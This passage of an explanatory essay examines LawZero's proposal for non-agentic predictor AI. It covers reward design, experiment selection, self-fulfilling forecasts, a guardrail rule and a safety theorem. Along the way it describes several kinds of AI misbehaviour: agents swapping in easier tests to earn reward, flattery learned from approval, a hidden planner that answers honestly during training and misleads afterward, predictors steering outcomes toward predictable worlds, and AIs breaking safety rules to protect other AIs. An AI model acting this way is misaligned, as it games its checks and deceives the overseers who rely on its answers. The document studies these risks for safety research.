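Guessing has a similar cause, and developers can discourage it by deducting points for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering pays only when

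p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 75%. But this teaches the model to respect only one threshold. A doctor may want to act on a 20% chance of a dangerous infection, and needs the probability itself. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence is a better solution, and the MIT experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggest that it works.

Bengio blames flattery on training that rewards models for approval, and this flattery can confirm a user's false beliefs. Raters can also miss a mistake that the model has hidden well. A program that compares the model's number with the correct answer gives the same score however politely the model presents it.

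AI systems are also too generous when they judge other people's work. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while AI judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The researchers then trained a model on the scientists' recorded preferences to predict which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. It outperformed the leading AI judges by up to 27%. This was close to predictive training, because the model learned from existing ratings, which it could not influence.

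### Which rewards depend on the world

LawZero's consequence invariance requirement forbids selecting predictors for the effects of their predictions. This rules out rewarding a model for user approval, because that reward depends on how a person reacts, and the model can get a higher reward by changing what that person believes or feels. It also rules out rewards for completing tasks in the outside world, such as making a sale.

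A proof checker's verdict depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, so the model cannot change it by influencing anyone. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence invariance rules out forms of reinforcement learning that give a system preferences about future states of the world. A reward for valid proofs doesn't seem to create such preferences.

But they also describe a stricter condition, that each update should depend only on a fixed set of data and the prior. A model that learns from its own attempted proofs keeps adding to its data, and what it adds depends on what it has learned so far. This seems to break the stricter condition even though no proof leaves the training computer.

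LawZero could avoid the problem by collecting many attempted proofs in advance, running the checker on all of them, and recording the verdicts as facts. The predictor would then learn to estimate whether a proof is valid, and a scaffold would search for proofs. This would probably be less efficient than letting the model practice, because many of the collected attempts would be too easy or too hard to teach it much.

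Tests of computer programs are a harder case. If the tests are fixed and the program runs on a sealed computer, the reward depends only on the program. But an agent that works on a research task for hours also creates and changes files, and its reward depends on the state in which it leaves the computer. The agent could learn to prefer some of these states over others, including one in which it has replaced the tests with easier ones. If the computer is connected to the internet, the agent's actions can also affect the outside world.

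A reward that doesn't depend on the outside world during training can still teach a model to write what people would like to read. Developers often replace human raters with a network that predicts their scores. Once they fix that network, its score depends only on the text, just as a proof checker's verdict depends only on the proof, but the model is still rewarded for text that raters would probably like. The wording about preferences for future states of the world covers this case, but applying it requires judging what a reward will teach. A reward for clear explanations, for example, might teach a model to be accurate and well organized, or to leave readers feeling that they have understood.

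## Choosing and running experiments without an agent

Many scientific questions can only be answered by experiment. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a predictor to guide experiments that people carry out. The predictor keeps a distribution over the theories that might explain the data, and other software uses its probabilities to propose experiments that would distinguish between those theories. People perform or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues say this removes the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery.

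### How much an experiment is expected to teach

Suppose a strain of yeast grows slowly, either because it lacks an enzyme or because its outer membrane leaks, and we consider the two explanations equally likely. We could feed it the substance that the enzyme normally makes and see whether it recovers. The probability of recovery is 0.9 if the enzyme is missing and 0.1 if the membrane leaks.

We can measure our uncertainty over the theories in bits:

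H = −Σ P(T) × log₂ P(T)

Here T is a theory, and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely theories give 1 bit. If the yeast recovers, the probability of the enzyme theory rises to 0.9, and if it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.1. Either way 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so we expect the feeding test to remove 0.53 bits. This is its expected information gain, the drop in uncertainty over theories that an experiment is expected to bring:

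Gain(e) = H(T) − Σ P(o | e) × H(T | o, e)

Here e is the experiment, o is a possible outcome, and H(T | o, e) is the uncertainty that remains after we see that outcome.

| Test | Chance of recovery if the enzyme is missing | Chance of recovery if the membrane leaks | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the yeast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Warm the yeast | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| Move it to another shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

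We would have to repeat the warming test at least 19 times to expect as much information as one feeding test gives. Recovery has a probability of one half before each of the three tests, so their results are equally hard to predict, even though the tests aren't equally informative. A result can be hard to predict just because it is noisy. For the two lamps that always agree, the formula correctly gives an expected gain of zero for watching them once more and 0.31 bits for forcing lamp X on once.

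Two feeding tests together provide 0.74 bits, less than the sum of their separate gains, because the second result partly repeats the first. A laboratory that runs a thousand tests at once therefore needs a varied set, or many of the results will repeat the same information.

The calculation covers only the theories on the list. If the yeast grows slowly because someone contaminated its food, the feeding test still has a calculated gain of 0.53 bits, even though it can only help us choose between two wrong answers. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that a program choosing experiments should also be able to stop and call for help when none of its theories is adequate, and finds that existing systems have no verifiable signal for this. The formula also doesn't measure importance. It can give the same value to a test about a cure for malaria and a test about the color of a beetle,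 so people still have to pick the question.

### Training the experiment generator

A program can't calculate the gain of every possible experiment, because even 20 ingredients at ten doses each make 10²⁰ mixtures. Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to estimate the gain of any experiment and another to propose experiments with high estimated gain.

The estimator learns from imagined experiments. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment, and the predictor draws a theory at random according to its current probabilities. It then draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is correct and that somebody has performed the experiment. Each imagined run gets a score:

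g = log₂ [ P(o | T, e) / P(o | e) ]

If the program draws the feeding test, the enzyme theory and a recovery, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If it draws the same theory but no recovery, the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32, because that result would mislead us. The expected gain is the average score, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53. A network trained to predict these scores from a description of the experiment, with the smallest possible squared error, will learn this average. It can then estimate the gain of a new experiment in one step, without simulating hundreds of outcomes.

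The generator is a generative flow network (GFlowNet). A basic GFlowNet builds an object one choice at a time and produces each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, which here is the estimated gain. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) had already proposed using these networks to design experiments.

The generator's choices are like forks in branching water pipes. Training adjusts the flows until the water entering each fork equals the water leaving it, and the amount that reaches each finished experiment equals its reward. For example, the generator might first choose whether to warm the yeast or add something to it. If it adds something, it then chooses between food and a dye that reveals leaks. Each experiment's reward is its gain, which is 0.53 bits for food, 0.40 for dye and 0.03 for warming. The pipe for adding something must therefore carry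 0.93 units of water and the pipe for warming 0.03, so the generator adds something 97% of the time. Overall, it proposes food 55% of the time, dye 42% and warming 3%.

A program that maximized the gain would propose the feeding test every time. The GFlowNet proposes a more varied batch, which also helps if some of the estimates are wrong. But in practice, GFlowNets often get stuck on the good candidates they find early, according to *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025).

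Sampling experiments in strict proportion to their gain would also work poorly when bad experiments vastly outnumber good ones. If ten experiments have a gain of 0.53 bits and a million have a gain of 0.03, the generator will almost always propose one of the million. Raising the gains to the fourth power before sampling would give the ten good experiments about half the probability. Bengio and colleagues require only that the probability increase with the gain, which allows for this. But a higher power makes the generator behave more like a maximizer and more often pick experiments whose estimated gain is too high.

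### Whether the generator wants anything

Bengio and colleagues describe the generator's training procedure as using a reward. The procedure calculates this reward from the predictor's probabilities, and nobody runs the proposed experiments during training, so the generator can't raise its reward by changing anything in the world. Like the rule for choosing brittleness tests, the reward passes LawZero's symmetry test because it favors informative experiments without favoring either answer.

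The formula's definition of information already prevents some kinds of cheating. Killing all the yeast would make the next measurement easy to predict, but the information gain would be zero because both theories predict the same result for dead yeast. A system rewarded for being certain about the future, like the one that operates the traffic lights, could earn reward by making the future easier to predict.

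Other kinds of cheating have a high information gain even when it is calculated correctly. For example, if another laboratory already has the answer on its computers, a proposal to break in and read it could yield almost a full bit. Bengio and colleagues would not count any tampering with the sources of information as an experiment. They would also have the predictor treat its own computations as outside the imagined world, so that no proposal could involve altering its code. A copy of the predictor would act as a guardrail, rejecting dangerous or unethical experiments.

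Bengio and colleagues admit that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents, even without a formal reward. An experiment is a plan, so the warning also applies to the generator. The risk seems small if an experiment is just a list of ingredients and doses, because that format can't describe a break-in. If the generator can propose anything that English can describe, safety depends mostly on the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also suggest training narrow systems that learn from a general one but know about only one field. A generator that knew only yeast biology would have trouble planning actions outside that field, such as a break-in.

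### Robot scientists

A machine could choose experiments, run them and learn from the results, at least in a narrow field, before anyone had trained a language model on rewards. In the 2000s, Adam, a robot built by Ross King and others, studied the genes of baker's yeast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how Adam's software stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

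King's group at Chalmers University of Technology has since added language models to Adam's successor, Eve. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that the new system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. People still set the priorities, interpret the wider significance and oversee the ethics. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), the journal article on the system, reports that the group guided the language models with formal logic and experimental constraints because such models often struggle with logical structure.

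Researchers disagree about how much such systems have achieved. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, whereas *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026) finds no verified case of an agent making and experimentally confirming a truly new discovery from start to finish. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, published a correction in January 2026 that revised its claims about which materials were new and which it had made. The same survey describes tests on atomic-force microscopes in which AI systems that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do competent laboratory work. In the cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, people would do the laboratory work.

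### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

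GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, analyzed the results and wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. They also retested the leading mixtures by hand in small tubes, the format used for the headline cost figure.

The largest improvement came in the fourth round. By then the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the previous record. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing a senior scientist, helped select the designs. In the next two, the team selected valid designs at random, and the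 cost still fell. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the second model's ranking helped.

A program checked every design before the robots ran it, which limited what counted as an experiment. The check worked well, but two of the 480 plates still had serious flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for more of the others. The team then changed the check to prevent this.

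GPT-5's task was to lower the cost, not to find out why a mixture works. Mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, produced about twice as much protein as those without it (0.253 against 0.131 grams per liter). But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and it may have added it mostly to mixtures that were already good, just as the doctors in the earlier example gave a drug mostly to patients who would have survived anyway. A program that chose experiments for information would have reason to test pairs of mixtures that differed only in spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

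### DNA strands that stuck to everything

A Google study comes closer to the division of labor that Bengio and colleagues propose, because AI agents designed the molecules and people controlled the laboratory conditions. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked the agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a chosen protein. The targets were thrombin, which has natural grooves for DNA, and myoglobin, which doesn't. Each of the three rounds tested about 1,000 candidates and took about ten days.

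| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New thrombin designs that bound | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| New myoglobin designs that bound | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Myoglobin binders that bound to no other protein tested | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

The agents filled much of the second myoglobin round with a compact shape called a G-quadruplex, which seemed to bind well. An agent then analyzed the raw results and found that 97% of the strands that bound indiscriminately to several proteins had this shape. For the third round, the agents moved 72% of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and almost all the hits came from those designs. They also recommended changes to the laboratory procedure, but the researchers kept the binding solution the same throughout.

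Cutts and colleagues retested eight thrombin strands one at a time. The four that bound tightly all contained adapted versions of published designs, while the four entirely new ones bound weakly or hardly at all. Each round's hit rate is also compared with that of the round before, which shows the value of laboratory feedback more clearly than the value of using agents.

The study suggests that today's predictors are a poor basis for planning experiments. Cutts and colleagues checked 12 scores from existing prediction programs against the third myoglobin round, and ten did about as well as guessing or worse. The two useful scores measured only how well a strand folds and used no information about the target protein. The 25 strands that one structure predictor rated highest all failed to bind. An information gain calculated from such confident mistakes would also be wrong. A calibrated predictor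 would have given probabilities close to the average hit rate, and the calculation would then have favored running the experiment.

Training on the new results wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A classifier trained on the early rounds, before anyone had corrected for strands that stuck to the magnetic beads used in the test, learned to favor the sticky shape, and its predictions for later rounds were backwards. LawZero's predictor would avoid this mistake only if the Explainer proposed the beads as a possible cause and the right measurements were available. The Google team could detect the problem because it had tested the strands on bare beads and on other proteins. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes more generally that no laboratory, however autonomous, can detect a failure that nobody measures.

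### Weeks and seconds

Mathematicians and programmers can often check a candidate solution immediately and with almost no effort, and a proof that passes the checker is settled. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) credits this easy checking with AI's progress on bounds that had been open for decades, because a program can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, a strand that seems to stick to myoglobin might have bound to the bead instead.

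*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) likewise finds that AI discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked easily, formally and automatically. The aptamer rounds took ten days. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round of protein or antibody design takes three to six weeks, because the laboratory has to grow cells and purify the protein before testing it. GPT-5's reactions usually ran for 20 hours, but its last three rounds took two months, about 20 days each.

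If a scientist spends a full day approving the next batch, a 20-day round becomes 5% longer. Removing the scientist would therefore save almost no time, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Robots matter much more, since they let a laboratory test tens of thousands of mixtures. Good choices matter too, because a project may have only a handful of rounds, and Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and supplies dominate the cost of an autonomous laboratory. An agent may make better choices than a predictor with a fixed rule, which could be tested by giving both the same laboratory budget. Zitnik and colleagues envisage scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against the results, which is close to the role Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

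When a test takes only a second, waiting for a person's approval causes most of the delay, as in high-frequency trading. Much of the work before a biology experiment also consists of fast steps. In August 2026 Anthropic let its Claude models spend up to 48 hours designing small proteins that bind to chosen targets. Claude picked the binding sites, ran existing design and structure prediction programs, and screened the candidates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound in laboratory tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. The design work would have been much slower if a person had to approve every software run.

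*How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model also made more than 30 of these biology programs about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. Speed is quick to measure, so an agent can try a change, time the program and try another.

A fast loop of experiments can run unattended without a goal-trained model. Ordinary code could use a predictor to choose which candidate to test, run the test on a sealed computer and add the result to the data, thousands of times a day. This would work best where people can list the possible tests in advance. Rewriting 30 programs would be harder for a rule that looks only one test ahead, because many edits bring no gain until a later edit is made.

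## Whether a predictor stays free of goals

When ordinary code chooses the experiments or the actions, the trained network only has to supply probabilities. This arrangement is safe only if the network doesn't slant those probabilities to influence what happens. LawZero has a theorem meant to show that its training is unlikely to produce a network that does this. But even a predictor that doesn't slant its probabilities sometimes has more than one accurate answer, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome.

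### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. If the forecast is below one half, customers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. Otherwise, many of them withdraw their money and the probability is 0.9. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would both be accurate, so something other than the evidence about the bank has to determine which one the newspaper publishes.

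If developers rewarded the predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, as measured by the log score, it would learn to publish whichever self-fulfilling forecast had the lower average loss. The average loss is 0.20 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9, so the predictor would learn to keep customers calm. That good outcome is luck, because it depends on the two forecasts. If they were 0.2 and 0.95, the losses would be 0.50 and 0.20, and the predictor would learn to cause the run, since a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain calm. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that predictors may favor more predictable worlds in this way, and gives the example that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

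Rewarding accuracy can also make forecasts less accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is false, even though a true one exists. If publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability 0.45 + 0.25p, for example, only a forecast of 0.6 is accurate. But a forecast of 0.65 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2388 against 0.24), although the event then happens only 61% of the time. The exaggeration makes the event a little more certain, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

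For yes-or-no questions, the researchers found scores that make this error as small as we like if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Even those scores favor either the highest or the lowest of the self-fulfilling forecasts. In their bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling, but these scores would never favor 0.6.

Developers can keep a predictor from learning to prefer the world that is easier to predict by holding the outcomes fixed while they adjust the forecast. In the newspaper example, if the forecast starts at 0.3, runs happen 5% of the time, so training moves the forecast to 0.05, where it stays. If it starts at 0.6, it moves to 0.9. The forecast becomes accurate in both cases, but the starting point, which may be accidental, determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

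A predictor trained only on old records has never influenced its own data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that training on such records neither rewards nor penalizes a predictor for taking its influence into account. This training therefore does not determine how the predictor will behave once people start reading its forecasts.

### If nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. In their design, a random device occasionally hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. The oracle gets nothing for answers that people read:

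R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper score. I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. This design still trains the oracle with a reward, but *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) explained that a plain sequence predictor can answer the same kind of question without one.

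The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody uses it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts, but its published forecasts were too low.

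For warnings, people often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a forecast of a risk should ideally lead people to prevent what it predicts. A health ministry that asks how many people will die of a disease if nobody reads the forecast learns how many deaths there are to prevent. An investor who asks for next year's profits on the same assumption gets a wrong number if reading the forecast changes those profits.

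The method also needs real outcomes to score the hidden answers against. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to try it even when the answer is hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on the second's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds no clean way to make a predictor ignore all such indirect effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that an oracle that ignores every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and concludes that nobody yet knows how to train one.

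### Asking about each possible answer

LawZero would ask the predictor about each answer it might publish. Fornasiere and colleagues phrase the question roughly as "I know you may give a different answer, but how likely is this event if you answer q?" The question already fixes the published answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. For the bank, it returns 0.05 for every q below one half and 0.9 for every other q. Ordinary code then looks for values that satisfy

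q = Q(run | do(publish q))

and finds 0.05 and 0.9. The code has to pick one of them by a rule that people can read and check.

LawZero's researchers have suggested two rules. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a choice that ignores consequences, such as the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to one half, the code would publish 0.9 and start the run. In July, Bengio and colleagues allowed the code to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which is 0.05. The July rule seems better here, and it is no less open to inspection.

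Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose the government will support the bank only if the forecast probability of a run is at least one half, and that the actual probability is 0.2 with support and 0.8 without it. Bengio and colleagues would let the code choose the forecast with the smallest error, which here is about one half and still off by 0.3. The newspaper might do better to explain the situation than to print a single number.

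The predictor also has to know how people respond to forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering these questions accurately an open problem. Historical data rarely include two different forecasts about the same bank in the same month. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, then adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain whether a predictor would generalize from these situations to a real bank.

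### What training may not reward

Moving the choice into readable code is pointless if the predictor has already learned to favor certain outcomes. LawZero's main protection against this is consequence invariance. Under this requirement, the measure of error, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep may not favor a predictor because of the actual, expected, or desired effects of its answers.

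Developers could easily break the rule about saved versions by accident. Suppose a company releases two versions of a predictor for a month and keeps the one whose forecasts were more accurate. If one version's forecasts lead people to behave more predictably, that version has an advantage, so the company unintentionally rewards influence as well as accuracy.

The requirement doesn't stop a predictor from learning about consequences. Developers can train it to answer questions about what a forecast would cause. They can also record what a published forecast did cause and use that record in a later training run. Each run uses a fixed set of data, so a predictor can't improve its score in the current run by influencing the data for the next.

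Bengio and colleagues also formalize LawZero's symmetry test. For every relabeling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike.

The paper's example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the next step is to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the counter to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. If we swap left and right, the same predictor steers toward −10. If a predictor is unchanged by the swap, its forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 100%, so 60% at +5 requires 40% at −5. It can't steer toward +10 from both positions, because that would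 require forecasts above 50% at both.

The predictor could still steer toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also accept that it is hard to check from a predictor's answers alone whether its training met the requirement. The symmetry probably gives little protection in the bank example either, since a month with a run and a month without one are not mirror images.

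### The guardrail rule

The safety theorem assumes that code checks every answer before releasing it. People first define a harmful event H. For a proposed answer q, the code asks the predictor how much publication would raise the log-odds of H compared with publishing nothing:

Δ = logit Q(H | do(publish q)) − logit Q(H | do(publish nothing))

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the code withholds the answer.

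Let H be the bank run, and suppose its probability is 0.1 if the newspaper prints no forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises that probability to 0.9, so Δ, the change in log-odds, is 4.4. Publishing a forecast of 0.05 lowers the risk. With a threshold of 0.5 for Δ, the code would withhold the first forecast and release the second.

Because the rule uses odds, it is strict about rare disasters. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives a Δ of 0.69, the same as a rise from one third to one half. But 20 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.4 would all pass, and together they could multiply the odds of harm by nearly 3,000. The theorem therefore uses a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use.

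Forecasts have not consistently made today's agents safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared three ways of combining forecasts with an agent's decisions, using four language models. When forecasts constrained what the agent could do, one model, Terra, scored 5.8 percentage points higher on safety but 4.7 points lower on completing tasks. Agents that only received the forecasts often changed their actions without becoming safer. In one comparison they became less safe with forecasts from either of two predictors. The study did not test a predictor trained by LawZero's method, but it gives some reason to let forecasts block actions, as LawZero's rule does, instead of only advising the agent.

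### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole period of use. The Bayesian posterior, and not the predictor itself, is the judge of this. Their theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

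To define the two factors, we sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Training starts from random weights. In each band, some fraction of the random networks would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training then makes some networks in a band more common and others rarer, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

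Here is an invented example with only three bands:

| Loss | Chance that training has reached this band | Dangerous fraction before training | Dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a billion | 20 in a billion |
| Medium | 30% | 2 in a billion | 200 in a billion |
| Low | 60% | 5 in a billion | 50 in a billion |

With R_shell at 5 in a billion and C_bad at 100 (from the medium band), the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 500 in a billion. The true probability is 92 in a billion.

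The probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of reaching each band. No entry in that column can be larger than C_bad × R_shell, so the probability can't be larger either.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that both factors are small, and nobody can calculate either one for a real network. If training could multiply the dangerous fraction by a billion, the limit in the example would be 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once readers accept a limit on C_bad.

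Experiments could refute the assumption more easily than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding several would show that the fraction of dangerous predictors isn't small. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below one in a million, they would have to draw about three million predictors at random from a band of losses and find no dangerous ones. Random networks with a low loss are so rare that nobody could collect such a sample directly.

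The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If training converges, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. The theorem is meant to cover the period before convergence, when a predictor is capable but still imperfect.

### Ten thousand mistakes with one cause

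The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could gradually do severe harm to 100 healthy users only if the guardrail wrongly approved its messages at, say, 100 critical points for each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is

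0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number can be very different if the mistakes aren't independent, and a network's mistakes can be linked because it uses the same weights in every conversation. If it has learned that advising a lonely person to avoid friends is harmless, it may approve such advice every time. If one predictor in a thousand has this blind spot, and the blind spot covers all 10,000 critical messages, then at least one predictor in a thousand makes all 10,000 mistakes.

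Real predictors make such mistakes. AlphaFold 3 often still placed molecules in binding pockets that had been disrupted, probably because it relied on the same shortcut each time. A predictor with a blind spot has no goal, and Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But their definition of "dangerous" depends on what a predictor's answers would cause, so R_shell must include any blind spot that would cause enough harm. Training should remove the blind spots that the data expose but may leave others.

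An appendix to the paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming that errors are independent. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one direction for each possible question. Suppose there are a million directions, and 10,000 of them matter for some harm. A randomly oriented arrow will have about 1% of its squared length in those 10,000. The chance that it has even 2% there is at most about 10^−850. The calculation is correct for random arrows, but one blind spot can cause related errors on thousands of questions at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

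The other factor, C_bad, depends on whether anything in training guides the predictor toward harm. In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to show how rare successful plans are. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200. Go programs still win all the time because rewards for winning guide their training. LawZero argues that consequence invariance removes any such guidance toward harm.

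A program can also learn to play well without being rewarded for winning. If it learned only to predict the moves in records of experts' games, it would still play far better than a program that moves at random, because the experts chose those moves to win.

### Drives learned from text

A network that learns to continue text can pick up the drives of the people who wrote that text, such as the wish to survive or gain power. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain some cases where current AI systems misbehave in ways that don't serve the user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

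LawZero's reply is contextualization, which turns an expression of a goal into a record that somebody expressed it. The predictor has to explain why a prisoner pleads for freedom but is never trained to plead in the prisoner's voice. When a user asks in the factual form whether an action will cause harm, the answer should not depend on what any writer would want.

This reply works well for a predictor trained from scratch, provided the factual form keeps its meaning. It is weaker for LawZero's cheaper plan to continue training an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. The theorem's estimate of how rare dangerous patterns are applies to networks with random weights. They might be much more common among networks that start from a language model, and further training would have to remove them.

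Drives can also come from an agent that the predictor describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers asking a text predictor for a document that solves an extremely hard problem. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance that people will soon write such a document, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hostile AI already exists and would write it to manipulate readers. By these estimates, the hostile AI is a thousand times more likely to be the author, so the predictor will write what it predicts such an AI would write, even if it has no hostility of its own.

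LawZero's predictor outputs probabilities instead of documents, which removes most of this danger. Some of it could return through the Explainer, because users may read the statements it proposes. The predictor would assign low probabilities to false statements, but a selection of true ones can also mislead.

### A planner inside the network

Training might also produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal, which it need not have copied from anyone. Evan Hubinger and others described this possibility in 2019. Training changes networks that give inaccurate answers, so the planner could answer accurately during training and mislead people afterward.

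Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers this case too, since it counts harmful patterns of answers regardless of what produces them. Training never rewards the planner for reaching its goal. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so a planner couldn't store notes about its progress. But every copy of the network has the same weights, so separate copies might arrive at the same plan without notes.

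False answers would raise the network's loss, though perhaps only very slightly. Suppose the posterior gives a 90% chance of harm and the network answers 1%. Its expected log loss on that question is 3.8 higher than the posterior's. If it gives such answers to one question in a billion, its average loss rises by only about 0.000000004, so training would be unlikely to correct them.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require a substantial share of the training questions to be about safety, so that training penalizes a general habit of lying about it. This requirement is much less effective against a planner that lies only in rare situations that the training questions leave out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers it relatively unlikely that training on text will produce a deceptive planner, but still proposes examining the network's internal workings for one.

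### Theories that contain a schemer

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would contain no hidden planner, but the posterior could still give some weight to a theory that contains one. In one such theory, a schemer produces all the data and makes it match an honest theory's predictions, planning to depart from them at a moment it chooses. Until then, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't separate them.

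The preference for short theories can favor the honest theory over the schemer's. If the schemer takes ten extra bits to describe, its theory starts with 1/1,024 of the honest theory's probability, and that ratio holds as long as the two theories make the same predictions.

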